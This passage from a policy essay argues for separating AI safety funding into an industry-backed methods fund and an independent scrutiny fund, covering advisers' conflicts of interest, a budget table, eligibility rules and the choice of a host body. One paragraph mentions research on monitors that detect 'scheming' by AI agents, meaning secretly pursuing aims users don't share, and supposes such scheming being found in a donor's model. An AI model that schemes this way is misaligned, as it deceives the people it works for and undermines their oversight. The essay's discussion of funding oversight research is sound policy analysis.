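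The objection is harder to answer for the Alignment Project's advisers, because the people who understand the subject best often work or have worked for AI companies. Banning them would deprive the fund of some of its best advice. The fund would need only to publish each adviser's positions at AI companies, shares and income from the industry, and to keep anyone with a current tie to a company out of decisions about research on that company.

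### Separating methods from scrutiny

Many of these problems would be easier to manage if funders set up separate funds for two kinds of research. Companies could contribute to the fund for developing safety methods, but not to the fund for examining companies' products and conduct.

The Alignment Project is already close to being a methods fund. The AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* limits the project to funding work that develops "mitigations" for the risks of misaligned systems. The Institute's smaller Challenge Fund offers up to £200,000 for research on subjects such as cyber-attacks and the misuse of AI. The Institute's *Grants* page names no company donors to this fund. The Challenge Fund shows that the government can run a separate scheme without the industry's help, although it was not set up to investigate companies.

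The AI Safety Fund, by contrast, combines the two kinds of research, because it pays for evaluations that can test its donors' own products.

Separation need not reduce the budget for either kind of research. Suppose a government and a group of companies each have £10 million to give:

| Arrangement | Methods budget | Company share of methods | Scrutiny budget | Company share of scrutiny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
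| Both funds mix the money equally | £10 million | 50% | £10 million | 50% |
| Complete separation | £10 million | 100% | £10 million | 0% |
| Government gives £2 million of its money to methods | £12 million | 83% | £8 million | 0% |

Complete separation protects the scrutiny fund but leaves the methods fund entirely to companies, which might support only the approaches they already use. The government can counter this by putting some of its own money into methods, but then it has less for scrutiny. So the methods fund would still need independent reviewers and a public agenda.

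The hardest practical problem is deciding which fund a project belongs in. A new training method tested on a freely available model belongs in the methods fund, and an inquiry into an accident at a company belongs in the scrutiny fund. A standard evaluation is harder to place, because it is a technical tool that people will also use to rate the donors' products. A workable test is whether a plausible result could cost a particular donor money or support a rule against that donor. If so, the project should go to the scrutiny fund. Most evaluations would then go there, and public funders would have to replace the company money that now pays for some of them.

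A project can also shift from developing methods to studying a donor. In December 2025 the Frontier Model Forum announced more than $5 million for 11 grantees of the AI Safety Fund. One of them, Apollo Research, is building monitors to detect "scheming" by AI agents, which means secretly pursuing aims that their users don't share. Companies could use these monitors, but if Apollo tested one on a donor's model and detected scheming, the next study would be about that company. The team should be free to publish the finding and to apply to the scrutiny fund for the follow-up.

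Apollo has a grant from a company-backed fund and also assesses OpenAI from the inside, so a scrutiny fund would need a rule for organisations with industry ties. A strict rule would exclude any organisation that takes industry money. That would remove many of the people with the most experience of testing advanced models, and even METR accepted free credits from OpenAI. A milder rule would apply to each project. Researchers studying a company could have no income from it during the study or for a year before, and their organisation would have to disclose any other industry support. An organisation might still go easy on an important client, but the milder rule would leave enough people eligible to do the work.

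The scrutiny fund would also need a suitable host. The UK AI Security Institute is the obvious candidate because of its expertise, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before their release. But they point out that it has no legal power to make companies share their models and relies on their goodwill. If the Institute funded a study that embarrassed a company, the company could withhold its next model. The Institute would then have to weigh every grant for critical research against its own access to models.

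A funder with no such access to lose, like UK Research and Innovation, would be freer to support awkward projects. But it would have fewer specialists, so it might pick weaker proposals. Ministers could also pressure it, since they want AI companies to invest in Britain. The funder could borrow reviewers from the Institute for technical questions, as long as the Institute had no say in which companies the research examined.
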